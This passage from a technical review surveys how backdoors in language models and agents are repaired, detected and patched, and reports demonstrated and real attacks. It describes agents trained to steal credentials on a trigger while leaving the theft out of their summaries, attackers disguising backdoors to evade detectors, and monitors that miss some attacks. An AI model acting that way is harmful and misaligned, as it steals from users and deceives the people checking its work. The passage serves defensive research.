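The similarity of the triggers may explain part of the effect, because a model could learn to ignore any odd sequence of three words. When the team replaced one trigger with a row of emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, though removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. That pair was not among the strongest even before the change, so the test doesn't settle how much the form of the trigger matters. This matters for the company because Q is a normal sentence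 and might not resemble any decoy the company plants.

Removing the backdoors usually changed scores on general tests by less than a point. Planting them sometimes lowered scores more. Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 74.7 to 70.0, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 60.3 to 54.0. According to the paper's text, every model stayed within half a point of the original, which doesn't match its tables. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to the web text and not to the backdoors, but a company that followed their proposal would have to do similar training.

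### Decontamination in agents

Huang and colleagues tested the same proposal on Qwen3-8B agents that handle everyday, office and banking tasks. They first planted a backdoor. Then, acting as a defender who knew nothing about it, they planted a second one with a different trigger and action, and trained the agent to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. The triggers included the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style.

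Planting the defender's backdoor erased about half of the originals. It also changed how the agent responded to some original triggers. In 19 of the 100 cases where the new backdoor took hold, the agent still recognised the original trigger but no longer performed the original action. In 8 of those 19, it usually performed the defender's action instead. The defender should therefore choose a harmless action, in case the original trigger starts to produce it before the repair is finished.

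The next table shows how often removing one backdoor brought another one below a 5% success rate.

| Backdoors the attacker planted | What the defender removes | How the agent learns to react | Others below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The defender's own | Ignore the trigger | 21 of 22 |
| One | The defender's own | Announce it and decline the action | 14 of 18 |
| Two to four | The defender's own | Ignore the trigger | 19 of 21 |
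| Two to four | One of the attacker's | Ignore the trigger | 52 of 60 |

The result of 52 out of 60 is for a defender who already knows one of the attacker's triggers. The result of 19 out of 21 is more relevant to a defender who knows none, but the sample is small. The 60 cases are also not independent, because they come from only nine groups of backdoors, and the failures were concentrated. Removing the backdoor triggered by internet addresses had the least effect on the other backdoors, and in one group, a backdoor that transferred money when the user wrote in French still worked 100% of the time afterwards.

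Survival also depended on which model wrote the attacker's training examples, a detail a defender would be unlikely to know. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived the planting stage and recreated them using examples written by a different model. Both versions of each backdoor worked perfectly at first, but four of the five new ones disappeared when the defender planted another backdoor.

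In one repaired agent, Huang and colleagues estimated which words each layer's activity was promoting. The agent behaved normally, but words related to the original trigger still appeared in the intermediate layers. The agents that had learned to announce a trigger also still recognised it every time. Both findings suggest that the training suppressed some associations without erasing them.

The repaired agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as the original Qwen3-8B, which completed only 50% to 69%, depending on the type of task. But planting the backdoors at the researchers' usual learning rate left two agents able to complete almost no ordinary tasks, although the backdoors worked. Slightly higher and lower rates did much less damage. A defender should therefore test ordinary performance after planting as well as after the final repair. All the experiments used one model and one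 benchmark.

### Pruning, quantisation and mixing weights

Some repairs change the weights directly, with little or no training. Pruning sets some weights to zero, often in neurons that are inactive on clean data. *Fine-Pruning*, the 2018 study of image-recognition networks, found that pruning alone failed against an attack designed to withstand it, while pruning followed by fine-tuning weakened or removed backdoors. In language models, a backdoor may use the same attention heads as ordinary text, so there may be no inactive part to prune.

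Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to one of a small number of values. Developers use it to save memory, but the rounding might also damage a backdoor. In the toy model of the film classifier, b was −3 and the backdoor weight v was 8. With 4 bits, there are 16 possible values, evenly spaced from −8 to 8, so b would round to −2.67 and v would stay at 8. The attack success rate would rise slightly, from 99.3% to 99.5%, and the ordinary error rate would rise from 4.7% to 6.5%. A real backdoor depends on many weights, and rounding could affect them differently.

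A backdoor can work in a quantised model. Chapagain and colleagues trained poisoned adapters on 4-bit versions of three models, and the triggers changed 72% to almost 100% of the labels they targeted. But they quantised the models before the poisoning, so their results don't show what happens when a defender quantises a model that is already poisoned.

A defender with a clean model of the same design can average its weights with the poisoned model's. In the toy model, a clean copy has the same b but a v of zero, so equal averaging reduces v to 4 and the attack success rate to 73%. If the poisoned model makes up a quarter of the average, v falls to 2 and the success rate to 27%. This second mixture also keeps less of whatever useful training the poisoned model had.

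Kim and Lee tested a related method called Fine-mixing. It keeps a random half of the poisoned model's weights, takes the rest from a clean model, and fine-tunes the result, which in this test was done on 128 clean examples. It also replaces the stored representations of suspicious words. The table compares Fine-mixing with clean fine-tuning alone and with MB-Defense, for backdoors that caused refusals.

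| Model | Trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Rare token | 87.6% | 87.6% | 69.3% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Sentence structure | 87.2% | 86.9% | 82.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed sentence | 86.7% | 85.8% | 83.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Chatbot's writing style | 87.0% | 50.5% | 27.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rare token | 42.2% | 16.1% | 3.2% | 0% |
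| Qwen3-8B | Sentence structure | 88.5% | 87.2% | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed sentence | 85.8% | 83.0% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chatbot's writing style | 35.8% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Fine-mixing worked well against three of the four triggers in Qwen3-8B and preserved more clean accuracy than MB-Defense in those cases. It did little against the sentence-structure trigger in either model and left three of the four backdoors in Llama-2-7B mostly intact.

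### Filters, random labels and examples in the prompt

Of the teams covered here, only Xu and colleagues tested defences on an actual instruction attack. They first tried two filters that examine text before the model answers. ONION uses a small language model to find and delete words that make the text less predictable. RAP inserts a word and checks how much the model's confidence changes, because confidence in a triggered answer tends to be unusually stable.

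Neither filter helped much. ONION lowered the success rate of the rewritten instructions by 0.35 to 3.52 percentage points, depending on the dataset. It deletes odd words, so it can't do much against a fluent instruction that contains none. In Kim and Lee's tests on Llama-2-7B, ONION roughly halved the success rate of a rare-token trigger but had no useful effect on the sentence-structure trigger.

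SEAM trains the poisoned model on randomly labelled data to erase the backdoor. It was effective against the instruction attack but substantially reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, which Xu and colleagues considered a serious obstacle to practical use.

Adding correctly answered examples to the prompt, two for each possible label, gave a more useful result. The table shows the attack success rate for the two versions of LLaMA2 70B.

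| Task | Base model | Base model with examples | Chat model | Chat model with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.5% | 48.6% | 76.3% | 42.2% |
| Hate speech | 83.3% | 64.3% | 45.6% | 28.5% |
| Emotion in tweets | 84.4% | 33.6% | 72.2% | 10.4% |

This method needs no access to the weights, so a company could use it with a model it reaches only through another firm's service. However, the examples make each prompt longer and leave the backdoor in the model. The attack's 48.6% success rate on film reviews is also far too high for the company to rely on examples alone, though they could reduce the damage while the company prepares a proper repair.

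### What the repairs require

The methods differ as much in the access and resources they require as in their results. The losses of ability in the table come from different tests, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | What the defender needs | Reported cost | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | The trigger and the weights | 20 steps, about 84 million tokens | Usually under 1 point |
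| Contrastive pairs | The weights, clean data and the poisoned data | Ten passes over the clean data | Mostly under 2 points |
| BEEAR | The weights and examples of good and bad behaviour | About 0.1 hours | None on the one test used |
| MB-Defense | Control of instruction tuning and 128 clean examples | 5–8 hours of tuning, then under an hour, on four GPUs | Up to 14 points in Qwen3-8B, compared with an unpoisoned model |
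| Decontamination in agents | The weights and recordings of suitable tasks | Two passes to plant and two to remove, on one GPU | About 4 points when the agent learns to ignore the trigger |
| Fine-mixing | The weights and a clean model of the same design | Up to five passes over 128 examples | 1–7 points in Qwen3-8B, compared with an unpoisoned model |
| ONION | The input text | A second model checks every input | Up to about 7 points in Kim and Lee's tests |
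| SEAM | The weights and data to relabel | Further training | Substantial |
| Examples in the prompt | The prompt | Longer prompts | Not given in the main results |

No trial of these nine methods used a backdoor designed to survive the method being tested. The agent experiments came closest by planting several backdoors at once, an obvious precaution for an attacker who expects a repair. Planting the defender's own backdoor then erased 36% of the originals, compared with 56% when the attacker had planted only one. Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to be hard to evade because an attacker would have to anticipate both of its alternating steps, but they leave testing this to future work. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to make a backdoor unlike the ones defenders usually remove. Researchers could start by testing these repairs on the backdoors that Cui and colleagues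 and Zhan and colleagues optimised to survive clean training.

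## Trials of methods that detect backdoors without the trigger

People have to suspect a backdoor before they can repair it, and ordinary testing rarely gives them a reason to, because a poisoned model usually looks normal unless a test happens to include the trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 3 × 10²³ different five-token phrases. Trying them all at a million phrases a second would take roughly 10 billion years, and wording Q is longer than five tokens.

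Detection methods therefore need some way to narrow the search. The best-known one uses text that the model has memorised from its training.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that works in four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. A fine-tuned model often outputs text close to one of its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens to vary the outputs. The models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. In models trained to repeat a hostile sentence, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

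The scanner then groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and looks for strings that appear in at least a third of those outputs. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

Next, it puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score. For fixed responses, the formula is roughly

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × uncertainty + 0.2 × likelihood of the normal answer

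A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. It was low for real triggers, apparently because the models processed them almost separately. Uncertainty is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and it drops when the attacker's output becomes nearly certain. The last term drops when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

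Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behavior. In the test for fixed responses, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. In the test for insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

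Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a hostile sentence and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It often recovered only part of the trigger, but that was usually enough to set off the backdoor. In three of the six misses, pieces of the hostile sentence scored higher than the trigger, and in the other three, the trigger was not on the list of candidates.

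The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models in the fixed-response test, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Even a much lower rate would matter when scanning a public collection. If 10 of 1,000 models were poisoned and the false-alarm rate were 5%, the scanner would flag about 9 poisoned models and 50 clean ones.

The poisoning was also unusually heavy, with the trigger in half of the training examples. Xu and colleagues' instruction attack needed only about 1%, and a model may memorise a trigger less well when it is that rare. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the extraction step on a backdoor triggered by a meaning instead of a fixed string, with the trigger in about 5% of the training examples. They found only weak evidence of memorisation.

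The scanner requires no training, but it needs the model's weights because it examines attention, which a company can't see when it uses a model through another firm's service. Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints for identifying a model, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

### Searching for a feared behaviour

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what behaviour to look for. Every capable model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt says "Respond Spanish:". A search for phrases that change a model's behaviour would find all of these rules.

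Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. That is true of its first three steps, apart from some tuning of the formula, but the last step uses one test for fixed responses and another for insecure code. Both tests could miss a backdoor that does something else.

The full paper, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), describes a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The simulated defender has the weights and knows the feared behaviour, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

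The simplest search was the most successful. The researchers attached each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to roughly 150 test prompts and ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A real defender would do worse, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and tested every candidate in the position used during poisoning. The results show that a defender can often recognise a trigger once it is on the list, which is much easier than finding a phrase of unknown length.

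Methods that build a trigger piece by piece, guided by the model's gradients, never recovered the planted one. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks interfered with the simple search too. In one poisoned Qwen model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the real trigger's top ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a hit proves someone can elicit the behaviour, but not that anyone planted a trigger.

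A measure of curvature had some success at separating planted triggers from jailbreaks. It tracks how strongly the model's internal refusal signal depends on both the input and the weights in its last layers. Planted triggers tended to weaken this dependence more than jailbreaks did. According to the LessWrong post, combining this measure with the strength of the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient-guided searches.

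### Comparing the model with a clean relative

A defender who has a trustworthy version of the same model can compare the two for signs of poisoning, though crude comparisons don't reveal the trigger. In the LessWrong post, the poisoned models scored from roughly 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than clean fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, while scores on three other benchmarks hardly differed. A company could treat this difference as a warning only if it had a clean model with otherwise identical fine-tuning, which it rarely would. The size of the model's internal signal for refusal was even less useful, because it was nearly the same in clean and poisoned models.

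Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gets much closer to the trigger by subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's. The method never runs the suspect model. It calculates how strongly the changed weights in the early layers would act on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are misleading, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. The method therefore compares each score with those from at least five harmless fine-tunes of the same base model:

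z = (token's score − its average score in clean models) / its usual spread in clean models

Suppose one token scores 9.0, with a clean average of 8.9 and a spread of 0.5, which gives a z of 0.2. Another scores 5.2, with a clean average of 4.0 and a spread of 0.2, which gives a z of 6. The second token is the one to investigate, even though its raw score is lower.

The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. These backdoors were all in two models with fewer than 400 million weights. When Khilar simulated an attacker who knew the formula, the method failed on both triggers tested, and the backdoors still worked perfectly. The method is also a poor guide to where to make a repair, since restoring the original values of all the weights it had read left the attack success rate at 97%.

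In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the prompt contained a certain year. Kumar then trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between that model's activations and the base model's as both ran. The best feature flagged a quarter of the prompts that contained the trigger (25% recall) and no prompts without it (100% precision).

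Both figures depend on the scoring rule. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have flagged more than a quarter of them. Reaching that maximum shows that the difference between the models clearly reflects the trigger. But Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which prompts contained the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do that, so the study tests only part of what a real scan would require.

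Haselhorst and colleagues avoid this problem and don't need the exact base model. They train a clean relative of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. The prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the relative learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and look for the groups where the activations differ most.

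One of their backdoors worked only when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above average, and those about an obsession with another fictional series scored about 3. Neither kind of prompt set off the backdoor, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of the trigger. The test was somewhat generous, because the researchers had included a few groups they knew were close to the triggers.

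The method is much weaker on triggers that are arbitrary strings, which no other text resembles in meaning. For two models that a memorised string could jailbreak, groups of dangerous requests scored highest. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the string. Ordinary fine-tuning could also explain part of the signal, because different teams' fine-tuned models often handle such requests differently. All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion weights.

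An attacker could try to evade detectors that compare activations by training the backdoored model to resemble a clean one. The two teams that tried this got mixed results. Haselhorst and colleagues found that the training badly weakened the one backdoor they tested. In *ToxScreen*, it prevented most attacks on refusals from working and ruined the general abilities of one larger model, but several backdoors that changed the tone of answers still worked in smaller models. *ToxScreen* reports how well these disguised backdoors worked and how much they harmed the model, but not whether a detector would have missed them.

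### Why rewritten instructions are harder to find

The methods suit different triggers. The table leaves out Kumar's, because choosing the feature required the trigger.

| Method | What the defender needs | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorised text (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The weights | Fixed strings | Triggers that vary, and behaviours with no test |
| Trying tokens one by one (Hughes and colleagues) | The feared behaviour | Single tokens | Longer phrases, and models that are easy to jailbreak |
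| Comparing weights (Khilar) | The weights, the base model and clean fine-tunes of it | Fixed phrases with distinctive words | Common words, and attackers who know the method |
| Matching activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The weights, a clean relative and varied prompts | Topics, tones and situations | Arbitrary strings |

A meaning-based trigger has no single string to extract or look up. It can also be broader than the attacker intended. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor trained on various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. This breadth makes the backdoor easier to find by accident, but harder to describe well enough to test whether a repair has removed it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaning-based triggers from a known bad behaviour and succeeded only with toy backdoors.

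Wording Q is a fixed string, so Microsoft's scanner might extract it, but the later steps seem poorly suited to an instruction. The film classifier has to apply Q to the review, so it probably can't process Q separately from the rest of the prompt. Its normal answer is a single, nearly certain word, which leaves little uncertainty for the trigger to remove. An instruction to say "positive" or "negative" could make even an unpoisoned model give very similar answers to 24 unrelated questions. Similarly, in Microsoft's own test, an innocent phrase about becoming a doctor brought one clean Llama 2 model close to the threshold.

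Khilar's method would have to pick out Q from words common in ordinary instructions, and matching activations might highlight every unusual way of asking about a review. None of these teams tested an attack that changed only the instructions, so these are predictions.

The company could adapt the simple search by trying whole instructions instead of tokens. It would collect several thousand instructions written by people, run each on bad reviews, and compare the answers with those of an unpoisoned model. If it still has the training data, it should check that first. A wording that appears on 69 reviews, all positive, would stand out, because the probability of that happening by chance in a balanced collection is one in 2⁶⁹.

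### What a negative scan establishes

A negative scan lowers the probability of a backdoor more when the scanner is better at detecting that kind of backdoor, and not at all when it always misses that kind. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that a downloaded model is poisoned. If the scanner finds 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did in the fixed-response test, and raises no false alarms, a negative result lowers the chance to 1.3%. If half of the plausible backdoors are of a kind it can't detect, and it finds 88% of the rest, the chance falls only to 5.9%.

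Khilar summarises cryptographic proofs that an attacker can plant backdoors no efficient test can detect, even one with full access to the weights. The proofs therefore rule out an efficient scanner that works on every model from an untrusted source. But they cover only particular types of network and assume that the attacker sets the weights directly, so they don't show that someone who can only poison training data could plant such a backdoor.

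After a repair, a negative scan is even weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor. Microsoft's scanner flags a model only if a candidate trigger changes its behaviour, so it would miss a backdoor that further training had suppressed but not removed.

The company can check how far to trust its negative result by running the scanner on a model it knows is poisoned. It would plant a harmless backdoor of the kind it fears in a clean copy of the classifier, then give the copy the same later training as the real model. If the scanner misses the planted backdoor, the negative result on the real model is very weak evidence against that kind of attack.

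## Deployed models: what has been reported and how they can be patched

Researchers planted every backdoor in the experiments described so far. Reports about deployed models describe cheaper and more realistic demonstrations, as well as real attacks. In the real attacks, the attackers hid malicious code in model files and software packages instead of teaching a model a rule. A company can delete a malicious file, but a learned rule is harder to remove because it is stored in weights that the model also needs for ordinary work.

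### Demonstrations by researchers

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, demonstrated in July 2026 how cheaply an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) can be poisoned. She first got the model to change its JavaScript conventions even when told not to, then made it write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Digital Trends reports that the second step took ten poisoned examples, the whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

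Other experiments have needed far more poison. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained agents to steal a user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. They made 161 training runs with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, and no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. The difference between the two tasks may explain much of the gap. Digital Trends mentions no trigger in Paxton-Fear's test, and a model that always writes unsafe code has less to learn than one that must do so only on cue. Pallakonda and colleagues also used a strict standard for success, requiring the theft to happen on at least 90% of triggered requests.

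Using too many poisoned examples made the backdoor easier to notice. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models misbehaved that rarely.

In the main tests, the agents uploaded the credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, usually alongside the command the user wanted, and never mentioned the upload in their replies. The original model, shown the same upload in its history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The researchers had inserted the upload into ordinary training conversations without changing the replies, so the agents learned to omit it without any reward for secrecy. Someone who checks an agent's work by reading its summary would not notice the theft.

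A trigger can also be a type of task, in which case a filter would have no odd phrase to look for. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models of different designs, each fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter. The models added potentially malicious code whenever they edited a file belonging to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, but behaved normally on every other task the company tried.

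Microsoft published two accounts of such attacks in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

The other account describes Lazarus, a technique that requires no training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the researchers changed fewer than ten dormant neurons, which are rarely active in normal use. The altered neurons detect a trigger, such as a change of date, and force the model to output the attacker's command. The attacker needs permission to modify the stored weights, which a stolen account or a compromised storage system could provide. A company that trained its own model is therefore exposed too.

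Later training on clean data might have little effect on a Lazarus backdoor, because such training hardly changes neurons that stay inactive on clean data. The press accounts of Lazarus don't include a test of this.

Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while implanting a neuron makes large changes to a few groups of weights. The comparison is much less promising for detecting an instruction attack, because the attacker's rule enters through ordinary fine-tuning and would probably change the weights just as broadly. It also requires a trustworthy original. Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe.

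Microsoft also suggests that AI agents could do the auditing, and reports that they can spot the altered weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, objects that Microsoft's article gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an auditor would catch an attacker who had planned to evade it. Tests of earlier detectors support him, since Khilar's method of reading triggers from changed weights failed once the simulated attacker knew the formula.

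### Attacks found in use

Some model file formats can carry program code that runs when a person loads the model. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models (at most 0.04%) on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. A safer file format or a malware scanner can deal with this ordinary malware, but neither would affect a rule like "if Q, then positive", which involves no code.

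Attackers also target the software around a model. On November 17, 2026, they published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, on PyPI, the official Python package repository. According to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, the added code stole passwords and access keys for several cloud services and OpenAI. It ran whenever Python started, even in programs that didn't use the toolkit, while the toolkit kept working normally.

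The malicious versions were on PyPI for less than an hour. Developers download the package almost 200,000 times a month, or about 280 times an hour on average. Microsoft told anyone who had installed those versions to rebuild the whole development environment and replace every password and key accessible from it, because going back to a clean version was not enough. The same advice would apply after a backdoored agent had sent out its user's credentials, since repairing the model would prevent further thefts but would not make the stolen keys safe again.

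None of these accounts documents an attacker using a learned backdoor against a deployed language model. Microsoft had not seen anyone use Lazarus when it published the technique, but Lazarus is only one method. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, points out that the public never hears about the most successful sabotage, since victims are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. Learned backdoors are also hard to recognise, so a company whose classifier mislabels some reviews will probably blame ordinary error.

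A model can behave as if it had a trigger without anyone having planted one. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. The finding did not prove intent, because training that shaped the model's political answers could have affected its code by accident. Stronger evidence of intent would have to come from outside the model's behaviour, such as poisoned examples in the training data or a record of who changed the weights.

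Whether or not the behavior was intended, a customer can start by comparing the model's answers to matched requests with and without the sensitive subject, and stop using the model for code if the difference is large. Intent matters more when the customer decides whether to trust the supplier's next model.

### Models built on other models

According to Zhan and colleagues, Composer 2, a coding model from the maker of the programming tool Cursor, is built on another company's open-weight model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor's developers continued Kimi K2.5's pre-training, gave it a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 as an example of how companies build agents and don't suggest that either model contains a backdoor.

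If a starting model did contain a backdoor, the product would inherit whatever later training failed to remove. In the paper's experiments, clean supervised training weakened inherited backdoors without eliminating them, and reinforcement learning then left them roughly unchanged. But the simplified training process didn't include continued pre-training, which might weaken a backdoor further, so the experiments can't show what percentage would survive in a product like Composer 2.

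Inheritance also makes repairs harder to distribute. If a publisher discovers that its model was poisoned and releases a corrected version, a company that has already fine-tuned the old weights for a product has to repeat its training on the new ones and test the result again. A customer who trained a LoRA adapter and kept it as a separate file might be able to use it with the corrected weights after only a few checks, if those weights are close to the old ones. A customer who merged the adapter into the old weights has this option only if they also kept the file.

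The owner of a hosted model, which customers reach over the internet, can replace the weights on its own servers, so every customer gets the corrected model without doing anything. The owner can also repair the model before telling the public about the trigger.

Nobody can do this for weights that people have already downloaded. The publisher can delete the files and issue a warning, but copies will remain on other people's machines, and some will have been compressed, fine-tuned or republished under a different name. Announcing the trigger would help the owners of those copies test and filter them, but it would also show potential attackers how to use the backdoor.

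A hosted product built on downloaded weights falls between these cases. Its owner can switch it off in minutes but may need much longer to produce an equally good replacement. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that removing Chinese open-weight models after American companies had adopted them would take years, The Record reported. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples of adopters.

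### Comparing the patches

The company with the poisoned film classifier has six main options. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a company that hosts a fairly small model and has kept its data and checkpoints.

| Patch | What the company must know | Speed | Main cost | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the trigger | The trigger and its close variants | Minutes to hours | Some legitimate requests rejected | The whole backdoor |
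| Add correct examples to the prompt | The task and its correct answers | Hours | Longer prompts | The whole backdoor, often still active |
| Train on counterexamples | The trigger, or at least the unwanted behaviour | Hours to days | Training and a full round of tests | A suppressed association, or other triggers |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | When the poison entered | Minutes to hours | Everything the model learned since | Poison from before the checkpoint |
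| Retrain from filtered data | Which data were bad | Days to months | The most computing | Poison that the filter missed |
| Withdraw the model | Only that the risk is too high | Minutes | The service itself | Downloaded copies and models built on them |

Blocking the trigger works best when users can do without it. Few customers would miss wording Q, since they can ask the same question in other words. But many agents need to know the date, so a filter that removed the year from every prompt would break legitimate work. For AISLE's models, blocking the trigger would mean no longer using them on Linux kernel code. Pallakonda and colleagues add that nobody can filter a trigger without knowing what it is.

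Xu and colleagues' tests showed that correct examples in the prompt can serve as a stopgap for a classifier. For an agent, the examples would have to show correct actions in situations like the one that triggers the attack, which is difficult when the company doesn't know what the trigger is.

Claims about how well counterexample training works sometimes go beyond the evidence. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, which discusses experiments by Souly and colleagues, concludes that the safety training companies already do can largely fix backdoors. But the most effective repairs in those experiments used examples aimed at the planted behaviour, answering in German. Ordinary safety data would contain few such examples unless somebody already suspected the problem. The same article quotes Anthropic's caution that more complex behaviour, such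 as inserting backdoors into code, might not follow the same pattern.

To choose an earlier checkpoint to return to, the company needs to know when the poisoning began, and testing old checkpoints with Q can suggest a date that is too late. Suppose the attack success rate is 5% at checkpoint 10, 8% at checkpoint 11 and 90% at checkpoint 15. Checkpoint 11 looks almost normal, but the model may already have learned part of the rule from the first few poisoned examples. The company should use its training records to find the batch that contained the first poisoned example and go back to a checkpoint from before that batch. It also has to remove all the poisoned examples before it resumes training, or the model will learn the rule again.

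When retraining, the company should estimate how many poisoned examples its filter might have missed. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents leaves 25 out of 250, or 500 out of 5,000. Adding clean data won't necessarily make the remaining documents harmless, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data. Pallakonda and colleagues found the same for their agents.

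No single number of poisoned examples is safe in every case. Ten were enough for Paxton-Fear, while 100 documents failed in the pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues. Near the threshold, chance also matters. In one set of four runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, the final losses differed by less than 0.007, but the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The company therefore has to test the retrained model, because neither a normal training loss nor a good result from an earlier run shows that the backdoor is absent.

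Retraining without any of the bad data is called exact unlearning in the 2025 NIST taxonomy. The taxonomy also describes cryptographic hashes for training data, and these work for weights too. If the company records a hash whenever it saves a checkpoint, it can later detect any edits to the file, such as those a Lazarus attacker would make. It can't use the hash to confirm that the model was clean when it was saved.

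A sensible response would combine several of these patches. On the first day, the company could block Q and any close variants, then switch to a checkpoint from before the volunteer's contribution. That would give it time to search the data and retrain. Throughout, it should keep an isolated copy of the poisoned classifier, because checking whether its tests work requires a model known to react to Q.

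### Checking what an agent does

A harness can inspect an agent's actions before carrying them out, even when nobody knows the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a two-stage monitor. A small classifier first rates each tool call as safe, doubtful or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. For each critical call, a language model then checks whether the user's request in the conversation justifies it.

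In a test of 10,007 calls, this monitor caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate calls. The classifier alone would have wrongly flagged 16.35% of them. The average delay was about half a second per call. The language model had to review 42.9% of the calls, but the test contained unusually many malicious ones. In normal use, it would probably review closer to 16%.

An agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would still trigger about 17 false alarms. If its owner gets used to approving flagged calls without reading them, the monitor will offer little protection.

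Every malicious call in the test was the same upload to the same address, so the result shows that the monitor recognises this theft in many different conversations but provides little evidence about other attacks. AISLE's models would be a harder case, because the user asked for the file to be changed and the malicious code is part of the change. A monitor that checks only whether the user requested the edit would let the malicious code through, so someone would have to review the code itself.

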